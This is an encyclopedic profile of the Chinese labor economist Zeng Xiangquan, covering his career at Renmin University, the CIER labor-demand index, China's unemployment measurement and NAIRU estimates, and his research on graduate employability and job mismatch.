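# Zeng Xiangquan: labor economist and employment researcher at Renmin University of China

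## Training, university posts and advisory roles

Zeng Xiangquan (曾湘泉) is a Chinese labor economist and a professor at Renmin University of China in Beijing. He was dean of the university's School of Labor and Human Resources for many years, and has directed its China Institute for Employment Research (CIER) since it opened. Most of his research concerns how to measure unemployment in China and why employers there struggle to fill jobs while graduates struggle to find them. He has also written on working hours, foreign trade and personnel management.

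The Chinese government sets annual employment targets, which for 2026 are 12 million new urban jobs and an urban unemployment rate of around 5.5 percent (Cheng, *China to promote high-quality and full employment, draft government work report*, 2026). In June the State Council, China's cabinet, followed with a plan for 2026 to 2030. One of its aims is to match people with jobs more efficiently (Xinhua, *China to further implement employment-first strategy in 2026-2030*, 2026). To meet such targets, officials need to know how many people are unemployed, and whether those people lack job openings or the skills to fill them. Zeng was publishing on these questions long before the current plan.

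On 28 March 2003, Zeng lectured to the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Communist Party, on employment trends around the world and China's employment policy. It was the third of the Politburo's collective study sessions, according to *双转型下的中国就业能力提升战略* (2010), a Peking University bulletin on a lecture about employability that Zeng gave there that year. The invitation is the best evidence of his standing because it shows that the leadership wanted to hear from him, but it does not show whether the lecture changed any policy.

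### Career

Zeng received his doctorate in economics from Renmin in 1987, according to IZA, a labor economics research network. Renmin's School of Labor and Human Resources was then four years old. The Global Labor Organization's *Report on Scientific Collaborations with Renmin University of China* dates the school's doctoral program in labor economics, the first in China, to 1994. Zeng therefore belongs to a generation that came to labor economics through general economics.

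Zeng was a visiting scholar in the United States on a Fulbright award from September 1998 to June 1999, and under a program of the DAAD, Germany's academic exchange service, from 2003 to 2005. In October 2008 he became a research fellow of IZA, an international network of labor researchers. By 2018 he had worked for more than two decades with the economist Klaus F. Zimmermann, who founded IZA and later became president of a similar network, the Global Labor Organization. Much of the information in English about Zeng's career comes from these two networks, and some comes from a friend of his.

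The dates of Zeng's deanship have to be inferred, but he was dean by April 2010 at the latest and had left by September 2018, probably by the middle of 2015. Peking University introduced him as dean in April 2010. An undated IZA profile still calls him dean, but it seems not to have been revised since he left the post. It must be later than October 2008, since it mentions the fellowship. In 2015 Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economics conference, listed him only as director of CIER. This suggests he had already stepped down, though a short speaker's profile may omit a second title. Renmin University of China's *School of Labor and Human Resources Holds a Reunion* (2018) gives firmer evidence that he had left, since it names Yang Weiguo as head of the School in September 2018.

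He stayed at the university. EconPapers' *Details about Xiangquan Zeng*, last updated in July 2019, lists the School among his workplaces, and the Global Labor Organization still described him as a Renmin professor in October 2023. That month the School celebrated its fortieth anniversary, and Zhao Zhong, by then its dean, gave Zeng and Zimmermann certificates for their work on international collaboration.

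### The School and the institute

The School of Labor and Human Resources teaches undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals. Its research, like Zeng's own, covers employment, income distribution, labor relations, personnel management and social security. The school includes both economists who study unemployment and specialists in how firms hire and pay.

CIER is a research institute within the university. It marked its tenth anniversary in October 2018, so it was founded in about 2008. Zimmermann spoke at the celebration, and the text of his speech is in *CIER Forecasting Workshop debates Chinese labor market & celebrates CIER’s 10th anniversary*, on his website. He said China had changed so much that traditional data sources had often become "meaningless", and that researchers needed new indicators. CIER had responded to this need in 2011 with the CIER index, which compares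 employers' demand for labor with the number of job applicants. The need for new indicators is a good reason for having the index, but it is less clear that it was the reason for founding the institute about three years earlier.

The institute regularly forecasts the labor market and holds seasonal meetings where academics, government experts and people from business discuss the outlook. The meeting of 18 October 2018 dealt with international trade tensions and their possible effects on jobs. CIER's analysts expected employment to decline, and the experts present agreed, according to the Global Labor Organization's *Employment in China*. The speakers included Liu Yuanchun, a vice-president of Renmin, and Zhang Xiaojian, whom the organization describes as a former labor minister. All of them praised the institute's importance, but their attendance is better evidence of its connections, since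 guests at an anniversary usually praise the host.

CIER also reports on particular parts of the labor market. Its report on blue-collar work found strong demand for general laborers, machine operators, packers and assemblers in the first three quarters of 2020. Zeng (2021) drew on that report in *制造业复苏明显 人才供需“错位”突出*, a newspaper column on the recovery of manufacturing.

### Advisory work

Zeng has served on several government advisory committees, according to IZA, which does not name them. He has been a vice-president of the China Association for Labor Studies (中国劳动学会) and of the Chinese Human Resource Development Association, and in 2010 he also chaired the labor association's teaching branch. In October 2023 he gave the opening speech at the annual meeting of the "Chinese Labor Society", apparently another English name for the labor association.

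In a May 2020 *China Daily* article, *Challenges, opportunities in China's changing job market*, Zeng called for a nationwide platform to share job postings, the outlook for different occupations, an index of job quality, and data on graduates and the unemployed. He signed the article as director of CIER and as a researcher at Renmin's National Academy of Development and Strategy. His 2023 comment piece *促进青年高质量充分就业的四个途径* ("Four ways to promote high-quality, full employment for young people") responded to that year's government work report, which had put the employment of graduates near the top of its agenda.

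For the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, Zeng has written three working papers, all of which RePEc, a public index of economics research, lists:

- a 2005 study of working time in China, with Lü Liang and Sa'ad Umar Idris, on the double task of standardizing working hours and making them more flexible
- a 2012 study of restructuring and social dialogue in the chemical industry, with Li Xiaoman and Chen Liwen
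- *Employment policy implementation mechanisms in China*, which he wrote alone and which appeared in 2014.

Zeng's 51-page paper from 2014 was part of an ILO project comparing how governments implement employment policy. The project also covered Argentina, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Brazil, Burkina Faso, South Korea, South Africa and the European Union, with separate attention to Britain and Germany. *Employment policy implementation mechanisms* (Islam, 2014) synthesizes the country studies and lists Zeng's paper among its references.

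The Chinese government proposes targets for jobs and unemployment in its annual work report, the National People's Congress deliberates on them, and the State Council issues longer-term plans. Public employment offices are partly responsible for finding work for individuals, and Zeng had studied these offices in some detail before he wrote for the ILO project. He examined labor market intermediaries, the channels that bring employers and job seekers together, in *劳动力市场中介与就业促进(中国就业战略报告2007)*, the 2007 volume of a series of reports on China's employment strategy. The main intermediaries at that time were the employment agencies under the Ministry of Labor and the "talent exchange centers" under the Ministry of Personnel. Private agencies, foreign-owned agencies and recruitment websites such as 51job and Zhaopin competed with them.

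Zeng's team surveyed 284 recruiting organizations, 3,165 employed people and 1,321 job seekers, 882 of them unemployed, in Beijing, Shanghai and Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province. The researchers also interviewed officials, job centers and companies. They used logistic regression, which estimates how factors change the odds of a choice, to test whether personal characteristics, location and local labor market conditions affected how people looked for work.

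They found that intermediaries had become more important as the labor market opened up, and that they helped people find work mainly by supplying information. Friends and relatives remained an important source of job information, although some job seekers gained much more from them than others. Unreliability, a lack of information, and poorly targeted services held the intermediaries back. Zeng recommended better-trained staff for the public employment service, performance management, more publicity for its services, and improved laws.

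These results come from three cities, including the country's two largest and richest. The study also looked separately at recruitment in insurance, so more than a third of the employed people it sampled (1,166) worked for insurance companies. The findings on how employees use intermediaries may therefore not hold for factory workers in a smaller city, for example.

### The dual transition

Zeng uses the term "dual transition" (双转型) for two changes that China has been going through at once: from farming to industry and services, and from a planned to a market economy. Most of his explanations of unemployment start from this dual transition.

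Zeng sets out the argument in English in *Research on the Strategy of Employability Improvement*. When an economy moves out of farming, employers need knowledge and skills that some existing workers lack. The result is structural unemployment, in which there are vacancies but job seekers are not suited to them. Zeng expects this in any developing country that reaches a certain stage. In China, the problem is harder because schools and training centers developed under central planning. They prepared people according to long-term plans and were never good at responding quickly to change, so the supply of suitable workers lags behind fast-changing demand.

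Planning also held back the development of employment agencies. The state used to manage personnel by plan, so the country had little need for agencies to match people with employers, and those that emerged after 1978 were immature. This leads to frictional unemployment, which arises because workers and employers take time to find each other. Job centers can shorten the search, but they cannot supply skills that applicants lack. Zeng's interests in job centers and university courses thus both stem from the effects of planning.

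In his Peking University lecture, Zeng distinguished both of these from cyclical unemployment, which comes from an economic downturn. His example was the winter of 2008 to 2009, when the international financial crisis hit migrant workers and graduates in China. He said this was the first time in thirty years of reform that a shock from foreign markets had raised unemployment in the country. The distinction matters for policy because a recovery in demand restores jobs lost in a slump but does little for people whose training does not suit the available work.

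The account is persuasive about why mismatch should be severe in China, but it does not show how much of the mismatch comes from industrial change, which other countries share, and how much from the legacy of planning. The answer would affect the remedy, because the legacy of planning should fade as schools and agencies adapt, while industries will keep changing.

### Books and reports

IZA credits Zeng with six books and more than fifty academic papers, a count that may well be out of date. Besides the 2007 report on intermediaries, the main books are:

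- *Research on the Strategy of Employability Improvement in the Context of Dual Transformation* (China Renmin University Press, 2010), on the skills of employees, students, veterans, rural migrants and the unemployed
- *Research on the Employment Strategy under Building a Well-off Society* (Economic Science Press, 2011), which includes a chapter by Zeng and Qing Shisong on the exchange rate and employment
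- *Quarterly Review of China's Employment Since the Financial Crisis* (Renmin University of China Press, 2015).

Zeng edited the 2010 and 2011 volumes. Their details come from East China Normal University's page for Qing, and the 2015 title comes from the speaker's profile at Les Rencontres Économiques.

Zeng's articles also cover management. In 2009 he published a paper with Kathryn Bartol, Liu Wei and Wu Kelu on whether employees share knowledge more readily when they feel secure in their jobs. It is by far his most cited work in RePEc, which makes management look like a larger part of his research than it is. The index lists his English-language publications but omits most of what he has written for Chinese readers, including the work that won him prizes in China.

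Peking University singled out two of those prize-winning works in 2010. 《变革中的就业环境与中国大学生就业》, published in 2004 in the *Economic Research Journal*, a Chinese academic journal, concerns graduates' job prospects in a changing labor market. 《面向市场的中国就业与失业测量》 is about how to measure employment and unemployment in China after its turn to the market.

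## Measuring unemployment and the demand for workers

For most of Zeng's career, China's official unemployment rate counted only people who had registered as jobless at a government office. To register today, a person must be of working age, able and willing to work, without a job, and a long-term resident of a town or city, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' 2025 yearbook. The older rules were narrower. In the 1990 census, which used the same idea of registration, the unemployed had to hold an urban *hukou*, the household registration that ties each citizen to a place. A rural migrant who lost a factory job in Shenzhen therefore did not count as unemployed. Lu Jingliang and Feng Shuaizhang (2025) set out these rules in the appendix to *中国城镇劳动力市场的演变*, a study of the urban labor market since 1984.

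Feng, Hu and Moffitt (2017), in *Long-run Trends in China's Urban Unemployment and Labor Force Participation*, argue that the registered unemployment rate was too low because many unemployed people did not qualify to register and others chose not to. Someone who looked for work through friends and relatives, an important channel in Zeng's 2007 survey, might also never visit the registration office. RePEc lists a four-page article on job search and intermediaries by Zeng and Cui Yuxue, published in the *International Labour Review* in 2008.

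Feng and colleagues estimated unemployment from 1988 to 2009 using a survey of urban households. They found that by about 2002 China's unemployment rate was higher than that of high-income countries, although the official figures showed it as lower (summarized in NBER's *Official Statistics Understate Chinese Unemployment Rate*). Their sample included only people with local urban registration, so even their estimates left out most migrants.

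The surveyed unemployment rate closes much of that gap. Interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask everyone aged 16 or over about the previous week. Anyone who worked for pay for at least an hour is employed. Someone without work is unemployed if they have looked for a job in the past three months and could start one within two weeks. Everyone else, including most students and people who do not want a job, is outside the labor force. The rate is then:

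unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100

The National Bureau of Statistics (2018) explains in *什么是调查失业率?* that the urban rate covers all long-term residents of towns and cities, whatever their *hukou*, and does not depend on registration. The bureau still values the register for directing employment services to people who need them.

Lu and Feng trace the first official questions about job search to a 1994 population survey. A regular labor force survey followed in 2005, but only twice a year. In 2009 the bureau added a monthly survey of 31 large cities to follow the effects of the financial crisis more closely. The national monthly survey started in 2016 and reached about 120,000 households a month by 2018. That year the bureau began publishing a monthly national rate, and the government put the surveyed rate among its main annual targets for the first time.

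### The NAIRU

*NAIRU in China* (Zeng and Yu, 2007) uses data for 1989 to 2004 to examine how much unemployment the government could remove by stimulating the economy, which the unemployment rate alone does not show. The Chinese original appeared a year earlier under a title that translates as "Measuring and Analyzing China's Natural Rate of Unemployment", according to Oriprobe's contents list for *Social Sciences in China* (2006). Zeng evidently thought the paper important, since he chose it as one of five publications for his 2015 speaker's profile at Les Rencontres Économiques.

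The natural rate is the lowest unemployment rate that an economy can sustain in the long run with stable inflation, as Feng and colleagues define it. Economists usually estimate it through the NAIRU, the unemployment rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. The idea comes from the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. A standard version is:

π = πᵉ − β(u − u*) + ε

Here π is inflation this year and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The actual unemployment rate is u, and u* is the NAIRU. The coefficient β measures how strongly inflation responds to the gap between u and u*, and ε stands for everything else that moves prices, such as a bad harvest or a jump in oil prices.

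Suppose people expect inflation to stay at last year's rate of 2 percent, the NAIRU is 5 percent and β is 0.5. (These figures are invented.) If unemployment falls to 4 percent, employers compete for workers, wages and prices rise faster, and inflation goes up to 2.5 percent. If unemployment stays at 5 percent, inflation stays at 2 percent.

Nobody observes u* directly, so economists work backwards. In the simplest method, they fit a line to past data, with the change in inflation on one side and unemployment on the other:

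change in inflation = a − βu

Inflation is steady when the right-hand side equals zero, so u* = a ÷ β. With a at 2.5 and β at 0.5, the NAIRU is 5 percent.

The unemployment that remains at the NAIRU is mostly frictional and structural, the two kinds that Zeng traces to the dual transition. Extra government spending cannot reduce this unemployment for long without raising inflation, but it can help when unemployment is well above the NAIRU.

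The standard objection is that economists cannot estimate the NAIRU precisely enough to tell these situations apart. In the example above, if the estimate of β were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the NAIRU would drop from 5 percent to about 4.2. Real estimates move by similar amounts. Zhao and Hogan (2006) calculated that the American NAIRU fell from 6.8 percent before 1997 to 4 percent afterwards. In the journal version of their paper, *Measuring the NAIRU*, the fall was from 6.7 to 5.2 percent. Their estimate for the later period thus changed by more than a percentage point, although they used the same general method and the United States has good statistics.

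The NAIRU was much harder to estimate for China between 1989 and 2004. The state was freeing prices, opening the country to trade and closing or shrinking state-owned firms. When officials lift a price control, inflation can rise for reasons unrelated to unemployment, and a researcher using a simple Phillips curve may mistake the rise for a sign of a tight labor market. The NAIRU was probably also changing, since people laid off by state firms often lacked the skills that new employers wanted. Estimating a single NAIRU for all sixteen years tends to average several different labor markets, while allowing it to vary leaves few years of data for estimating each value.

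Errors in the unemployment figures also affect estimates of the NAIRU. If the registered rate had always been, say, two points too low, an estimate of the NAIRU based on it would also be two points too low, but the gap between the registered rate and the NAIRU, which is what policymakers need, would be about right. The results of Feng and colleagues suggest that the error changed over time, which would make the gap wrong as well.

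There is still a reasonable case for making such estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *A Changing Natural Rate of Unemployment* (2006), written for American legislators, warns against putting too much weight on the gap between actual unemployment and the natural rate, but concedes that systematic policy would be difficult without some notion of full employment. The same is true in China, where an estimate of the NAIRU gives the government a rough check on whether its annual unemployment target is realistic, though it can hardly show whether the target should be 5 or 5.5 percent.

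### The CIER index

Unemployment figures describe people who want work and give little information about how many workers employers want. According to *企业劳动力需求变化及其动力* (Zhang Binbin, 2024), data on labor demand have long been scarce in China, even though changes in hiring are often an early sign of changes in employment. The CIER index, which Zeng's institute publishes with the recruitment company Zhaopin, was an early attempt to provide such data. It dates from January 2011 (Zhaopin, 2017), seven years before China began publishing the monthly surveyed unemployment rate.

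Zhaopin's *China Labor Market Perking Up in the Third Quarter 2016* (2016) gives the formula:

CIER index = job vacancies ÷ number of different people who apply for jobs

Both numbers cover the same period, usually a quarter, and come from Zhaopin's online platform. A person who applies for twenty jobs counts once. The publishers interpret a score above 1 as a sign that job seekers can be confident and a score below 1 as a sign that they cannot (Zhaopin, 2015).

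The index reached a record 2.91 in the last quarter of 2017, or 291 vacancies for every 100 applicants, according to Zhaopin's *China Labor Market Index Hits Record High in the Fourth Quarter* (2018). In the next quarter it fell to 1.91. Many Chinese workers look for a new job after the Lunar New Year, so applications jumped, and Zhaopin reported that openings declined as well. Because of this seasonal pattern, it is safer to compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier than with the one before it.

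A high score can also come from an industry with poor prospects for job seekers. In the third quarter of 2021, tutoring and education had the highest score of any industry, with about ten jobs for every applicant. The government had just cracked down on private tutoring, and competition for the remaining jobs had fallen, as the South China Morning Post's *China’s education, tutoring industry posts 10 available jobs for every applicant* reported. Because the ratio rises both when applicants leave and when employers offer more jobs, readers need to see the number of jobs and the number of applicants separately.

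Zhang tracked new job postings in five industries every week from May 2017 to early March 2023. Postings collapsed in the first half of 2020, when the pandemic began, and recovered quickly, but by early 2023 they were clearly below their 2017 level in all five industries. The number of vacancies can show such a decline even if applications fall at the same rate, which would leave the CIER index unchanged.

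Recruitment platforms also over-represent white-collar jobs and larger cities, and provide little information about manual work and rural counties, according to a 2026 ShanghaiTech University report based on about 40 million online job postings. The report advised against using the platforms' totals to estimate national employment. The same caution applies to the CIER index, which draws on a single platform. It misses both a builder who finds work through a cousin and the contractor who hires him. A national score of 2 therefore does not mean that China has two vacancies for every job seeker, though changes in the score may still be informative about the kinds of jobs that Zhaopin advertises.

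In the second quarter of 2018, the national index stood at 1.88, after the number of applicants had grown faster than the number of openings (Zhaopin). The institute and Zhaopin were still publishing the index in 2022, when the Changzhou government's *Changzhou ranks second in employment market prosperity index* listed the ten highest-scoring cities for the second quarter. Jiaxing, Changzhou and Ningbo led, and neither Beijing nor Shanghai made the list. More recently, Caixin's *China’s Labor Market Pivots Toward AI and Service Sectors* (2026) cites reports from the major recruitment platforms of strong demand in advanced manufacturing and modern services at the end of 2025.

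### How recently must the unemployed have looked for work?

In a March 2023 comment piece on youth employment, Zeng argued that China's surveyed unemployment rate overstated unemployment. He wrote that the rate would be lower under the ILO's definition, which requires people to have looked for work in the past four weeks, whereas China's allows twelve. He used this point to argue that China should worry less about the number of jobs and more about their quality and the mismatch between jobs and workers.

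He is right about the Chinese rule to within about a week. The official job-search window is three months, which is unusually long. The United States, Canada, Britain and Germany use four weeks and Japan uses one month, according to a 2026 comparison by the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training.

The statistics bureau nevertheless maintains that its definition matches ILO standards. The international definition printed in its yearbook requires people to have looked for work in a "specified recent period" but doesn't set the length. In 2013, the international conference that sets standards for labor statistics fixed the period at four weeks or one month. The period China uses is compatible with the older wording but not with the newer one.

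In a hypothetical labor force of 100 people, 6 are unemployed, and one of those 6 last looked for work eight weeks ago. The unemployment rate is 6.0 percent under the three-month rule. Under the four-week rule, that person no longer counts as part of the labor force, so the rate is 5 out of 99, or about 5.1 percent. A shorter window can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged, so Zeng is right about the direction of the effect, but his article gives no estimate of its size. For the rate to fall from 5.5 to 5.0 percent, roughly one unemployed person in ten would need to have last searched between one and three months earlier.

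The statistics bureau could calculate the difference without a new survey. Its interviewers already ask people without work whether they have looked for a job in the past three months and, separately, in the past month, according to the official outline of the 2025 labor force survey. They also ask people who are not looking why not, whether they want a job, and whether they could start within two weeks.

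Those further questions matter because the person in the example has not found a job. She may be waiting to hear from an employer, or caring for a sick parent for a few weeks. She may also be a discouraged worker, someone who wants a job but has stopped looking because she thinks there is none for her. Counting her as outside the labor force makes China's rate easier to compare with other countries' rates, but she still needs a job. The Chinese rate can therefore fairly be called "overstated" by international convention, but the word fits poorly if the aim is to count everyone who wants work and lacks it.

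This complicates Zeng's argument, because mismatch can itself discourage people from looking for work. A graduate whose degree does not suit the available jobs may apply for months and then give up. In *The Employment Challenges Facing China*, Cai Fang describes how older and informal workers similarly left the workforce after the pandemic hit. With a shorter window, more people like these would drop out of the unemployment rate sooner, so severe mismatch would help lower the rate.

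The obvious solution is to publish both rates, along with the number of people who want a job but have stopped looking. Publishing the participation rate, the share of working-age people who are either employed or unemployed, would also help because it falls when people give up looking. Lu and Feng point out that it is not among China's official indicators, so they calculated it themselves. For people aged 16 to 24 in towns and cities in November 2020, they combined a census employment rate of 31.5 percent with a surveyed unemployment rate of 12.8 percent to get a participation rate of 36.1 percent. Most of the other 64 percent were probably still studying, but the unemployment rate alone cannot show how many had given up looking for work.

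## Employability and the mismatch between graduates and jobs

Zeng's central argument is that mismatch is a bigger problem for China than the number of jobs. In his 2023 comment piece in the newspaper *Global Times*, he cited the job-search window and also the decline in the working-age population, which began in 2012 and eased the pressure to create jobs.

Structural mismatch occurs when vacancies stay open because job seekers' education, knowledge, skills or expectations do not match the jobs. Two imaginary towns with 100 job seekers each show how it differs from a general shortage of demand for workers. The first town has 100 vacancies, but ten job seekers lack the skills for the last ten posts, so they remain jobless and the posts stay empty. Training could put all ten to work. The second town has only 90 vacancies, and everyone has the skills for them. Ten people are still jobless, but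 no posts are empty, and training would only change which ten people are jobless.

Employability (就业能力) means the skills and attitudes that let a person find a job, keep it and do it well. The ILO's definition also includes making progress at work and coping with changes in working life, as Wang, Zeng and Yang (2011) note in *提升就业能力解决大学生结构性失业问题研究*, a study of unemployed graduates and the skills employers want. Much of Zeng's interest is in soft skills, such as communication, teamwork, responsibility and coping with pressure.

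### The 2010 lecture

In a lecture at Peking University's Graduate School of Education on 27 April 2010, Zeng argued at length that structural unemployment in China was fairly serious and appeared mainly as low employability.

He began by citing a 2007 Gallup finding that Chinese graduates' abilities met only 70 percent of what their work required, and a 2005 McKinsey report that fewer than 10 percent of graduates had the skills to work for a foreign company. McKinsey also expected China, which had about 5,000 managers with international experience, to need 75,000 within ten years. The McKinsey figures concern foreign firms and senior managers, so they are weak evidence about ordinary graduates applying to Chinese companies.

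Zeng's team surveyed companies in 2004. Employers said they valued dedication and communication most, and that graduates most lacked dedication, followed by basic problem-solving. In 2009 the team asked companies, university teachers and students in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, why graduates had trouble finding work. All three groups chose the gap between graduates' abilities and employers' needs as the most important long-term cause. About 56 percent of companies gave this answer, against 41 percent of students and 36 percent of teachers, according to Peking University's bulletin. The students' answer is more telling than the companies', because students have no motive to blame applicants rather than the pay companies offer.

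Another study compared what the oil company CNOOC wanted from petroleum engineers with what more than 500 students thought mattered.

| | The company | The students |
|---|---|---|
| Five most important | responsibility, dedication, speaking, ability to learn, problem-solving | problem-solving, foreign languages, planning and coordination, ability to learn, computer skills |
| Five least important | foreign languages, computer skills, innovation, supervision, leadership | responding to crises, drive to achieve, writing, leadership, supervision |

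Students ranked foreign languages and computer skills near the top, while the company ranked them near the bottom, though some students may have wanted English for a job elsewhere. The two agreed about problem-solving, the ability to learn, leadership and supervision. Students who had spent longer on internships held views closer to the company's. Internships may have taught them what employers want, though students who already thought like employers may also have sought longer internships.

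Zeng blamed the universities for much of the mismatch. Many wanted to become research universities, although the labor market needed more people with applied skills. At three petroleum universities, almost all the petroleum engineering teachers had come straight from academia and had little industry experience.

He also thought universities could teach only some soft skills. He divided these skills into three layers. Innate traits hardly change, so the remedy is to put people in jobs that suit them. Character forms in childhood, mainly through the family. Universities can do most with the outermost layer, the skills people apply directly at work.

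From this he derived a national strategy in five parts:

- Universities should decide which abilities each course is meant to develop, consult employers and former students, and hire managers and technical experts as part-time teachers. Zeng's model was a list of eight job requirements that employment agencies and business leaders in the American state of Maine drew up in 1993.
- The state should spend more on early education, and schools should pay more attention to character and values.
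- Teachers should train soft skills through realistic tasks within ordinary courses, instead of lecturing about them.
- Employers should say more clearly what they need and correct three errors of their own: relying too much on degrees, ignoring whether a person suits a post, and underestimating the long-term return on training.
- Universities and companies should set up internship programs together, as IBM had done.

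### Do more employable graduates find work?

Zeng also told the audience that employability had a significant effect on whether students found work and on their starting pay. The bulletin does not name the study behind this claim, but it was probably *就业能力、实习经历与高校毕业生就业* by Qing and Zeng (2009), which used a February 2008 online survey of people who had graduated in Shandong province in 2007. Graduates rated how much their work required each of 35 skills and how well they had mastered each one by graduation. The researchers gave more weight to the skills that mattered more in each person's work and converted the result to a score from 0 to 100 percent. The average was about 50 percent.

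To estimate the effect on finding work, they used a probit model, which turns a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability:

P(full-time job at graduation) = Φ(xβ)

Here x is the graduate's characteristics, such as employability score, sex and type of university, β is the weight of each, and Φ is the function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Among 956 graduates, those who scored ten percentage points higher on employability were about 3.2 points more likely to have a job. An internship related to the graduate's degree added 9 points, while other internships had no significant effect.

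Qing and Zeng concluded that employability was the decisive factor because it had the largest estimated effect. But that estimate compares a graduate who scores zero on employability with one who scores 100, a much wider gap than exists between real groups. Graduates of universities in Project 211, a government program for leading institutions, averaged 50.6 percent, and graduates of vocational colleges averaged 46.8 percent. By the paper's estimate, this difference would change the chance of having a job by only about one percentage point. Yet Project 211 graduates were 22 percentage points more likely to have a job than vocational graduates with the same score, and men were 13 points more likely than comparable women.

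The results for pay, from a sample of 2,171, are similar. An employability score ten points higher was associated with starting pay about 3 percent higher. Working in one of the four cities with provincial status, such as Beijing or Shanghai, was associated with pay nearly 50 percent higher than working in a smaller city. Employability helped, but where people studied and worked also mattered a great deal.

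Graduates scored themselves after they knew how their job search had gone, and those with good jobs may remember being better prepared than they were. The larger problem is that the study compares graduates from one province and one year, who were competing with each other. In the second imaginary town, with its 90 vacancies, employers would still choose the better communicators first. A survey there would also show that employability helps people get work, even though a lack of jobs caused the unemployment.

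Wang, Zeng and Yang tried to measure the skill gap. They collected 2,641 valid questionnaires from companies, teachers, final-year students and graduates who had been working for at least six months. The working graduates rated the skill level their jobs required and the level they had reached when they graduated, both on a five-point scale. The average gap was 0.18 points, but it was above 0.3 for professional knowledge and for comprehension and communication. The researchers regarded the gap as clear evidence of why graduates were unemployed. However, it is small, everyone who supplied the ratings had a job, and most new employees have something to learn. To link the gap to unemployment, the researchers would have needed to show that it was larger among unemployed graduates.

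### Factory jobs that students do not want

In his March 2021 column, Zeng wrote about a shortage of factory workers. He cited a study, which he did not name, showing that in the previous five years about 40 percent of students in manufacturing-related fields did not want to work in manufacturing.

These students had chosen relevant courses and were presumably learning relevant skills, so their reluctance is a mismatch of expectations that more training in the same skills would not remove. Zeng wanted society to respect blue-collar work more and to judge talent by the value people create instead of by their degrees. In the short term, he wrote, employers should adjust working conditions to what workers want.

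The advice to employers is the more practical part, because a factory can shorten shifts or improve its dormitories within months, while public respect changes slowly. The advice also makes employers partly responsible for unfilled jobs. If a plant cannot recruit at its current wages and hours, the cause may be the job it offers, and calling the result a "talent shortage" hides that.

### Education, knowledge and skills

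In the 2023 article, Zeng divided the mismatch into three kinds. The first is in education, because many jobs do not require advanced degrees. Someone with a master's degree might end up doing clerical work that a school leaver could do. The second is in knowledge, because industries change faster than courses. A marketing graduate may have studied print advertising and then apply to a firm that sells everything online. The third is in skills. Workers still need to be able to read, do arithmetic and use computers, but service and digital work increasingly requires soft skills too, so a good programmer who cannot explain a product to a customer may fail an interview.

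Zeng added that the traditional belief that good students should become officials makes the problem worse, since graduates avoid factories and service jobs. A survey by the recruitment site 51job is consistent with this. A quarter of students due to graduate in 2026 planned to enter the civil service or similar work, and 36 percent planned to join a company (Daiwa Institute of Research, 2026). Tradition may not be the reason, though, since government posts also offer security, which is especially attractive when private firms are cutting jobs.

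His main proposal was to move university teaching from passing on knowledge to building abilities. He wanted each degree program to list the knowledge and abilities that related jobs require, and some narrow programs to become broader. As an example of good teaching, he described a marketing class he had observed in Turin, Italy, about fifteen years earlier. Five students took turns presenting a plan to sell a simple Motorola phone, and the teacher, who was Motorola's head of sales for the Turin area, criticized each plan on the spot. Classes that small would be expensive to provide in a country with more than ten million graduates a year.

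He also wanted employers to assess people against a clear description of the job. He wrote that a research university needs lecturers with doctorates who publish, but a teaching university should care more about practical experience and need not require a doctorate or papers. This matters for the mismatch between education and jobs because students have good reason to collect the degrees employers demand, even when the work does not need them.

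Zeng called for professional career advisers in schools, universities and employment agencies to help people choose suitable courses and form realistic expectations. Qing and Zeng had earlier found that existing university career services had no significant effect on finding work or on pay, perhaps because they mostly organized job fairs.

Zeng's last proposal on hiring was a regulation against discrimination. Some job advertisements ask for only men, people under 35 or applicants with a master's degree, and some specify height or place of birth. China's Employment Promotion Law has a chapter on fair employment, but Zeng argued that it does not define discrimination clearly. The laws on labor disputes and inspection are written for workers who already have an employment relationship, so they give little help to someone an employer refused to hire.

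The Shandong study gives this proposal some support, since men were more likely to have a job than women with the same employability score. Qing and Zeng suggested two explanations: employers may have seen strengths that the survey did not measure, or they may have judged women by stereotypes. If the second is right, women's lower chances are not due to lower employability. A regulation could make hiring fairer, but it would not by itself increase the number of jobs.

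### Too few skills or too few jobs?

Competition among graduates has grown since Zeng's article. Zuo reports in *China braces for record 12.7 million graduates entering tight job market* that China had 11.58 million new graduates in 2023 and 12.22 million in 2025, and expected 12.7 million in 2026. Wang and Wang (2026) report in *2027届全国普通高校毕业生规模预计1299万人* that the education ministry forecasts 12.99 million for 2027.

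The unemployment rate for urban 16- to 24-year-olds, which excludes students but includes non-graduates, was 17.8 percent in July 2025, according to CKGSB's *China's Employment Crossroads*. In August 2026 it reached 18.9 percent, matching the highest rate under the current method, according to Cheng's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026). By October it had fallen to 17.2 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for people aged 30 to 59, according to 钛媒体's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026).

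The difference between the age groups could arise because young people lack skills that older workers have. Weak demand could also explain it, since a company with falling sales usually stops hiring before it dismisses staff, which hurts new graduates first.

There is good evidence that vacancies and job seekers exist side by side. Caixin Global's *China’s Labor Market Faces Severe Structural Mismatch, Report Finds* (2026) describes fierce competition for office jobs and too few applicants for blue-collar and service work. According to Xinhua, the State Council's employment plan of June 2026 treats the mismatch between labor supply and demand as the main problem. Some of the largest numbers deserve more caution. In *出实招助毕业生更好就业*, a *People's Daily* commentary, Wu Dan (2025) mentioned that year's graduates alongside an estimated shortage of almost 30 million skilled people in ten manufacturing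 fields. Such an estimate measures what industries may need, not how many jobs firms are advertising.

It is harder to show that graduates are out of work because of low employability. Zeng conceded in 2023 that university expansion had contributed to some extent, but said surveys showed that individuals' abilities and attitudes mattered more. In *人工智能大语言模型技术影响下的劳动力市场求职错配情况报告*, Peking University's National School of Development and Zhaopin (2025) studied more than 1.62 million pairings of applicants and jobs from January 2021 to July 2025. They found that nearly 60 percent of applications likely to end in a hire were for jobs that required less education than the applicant had. Nearly 45 percent of applicants with a college education were matched with jobs outside their field. Both problems had tended to get worse.

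These figures fit Zeng's mismatches of education and knowledge, but weak demand for graduates could be causing those mismatches. When graduate jobs are scarce, people who need an income apply for work below their level or outside their field. In that case, better courses would give them abilities that their jobs still would not use.

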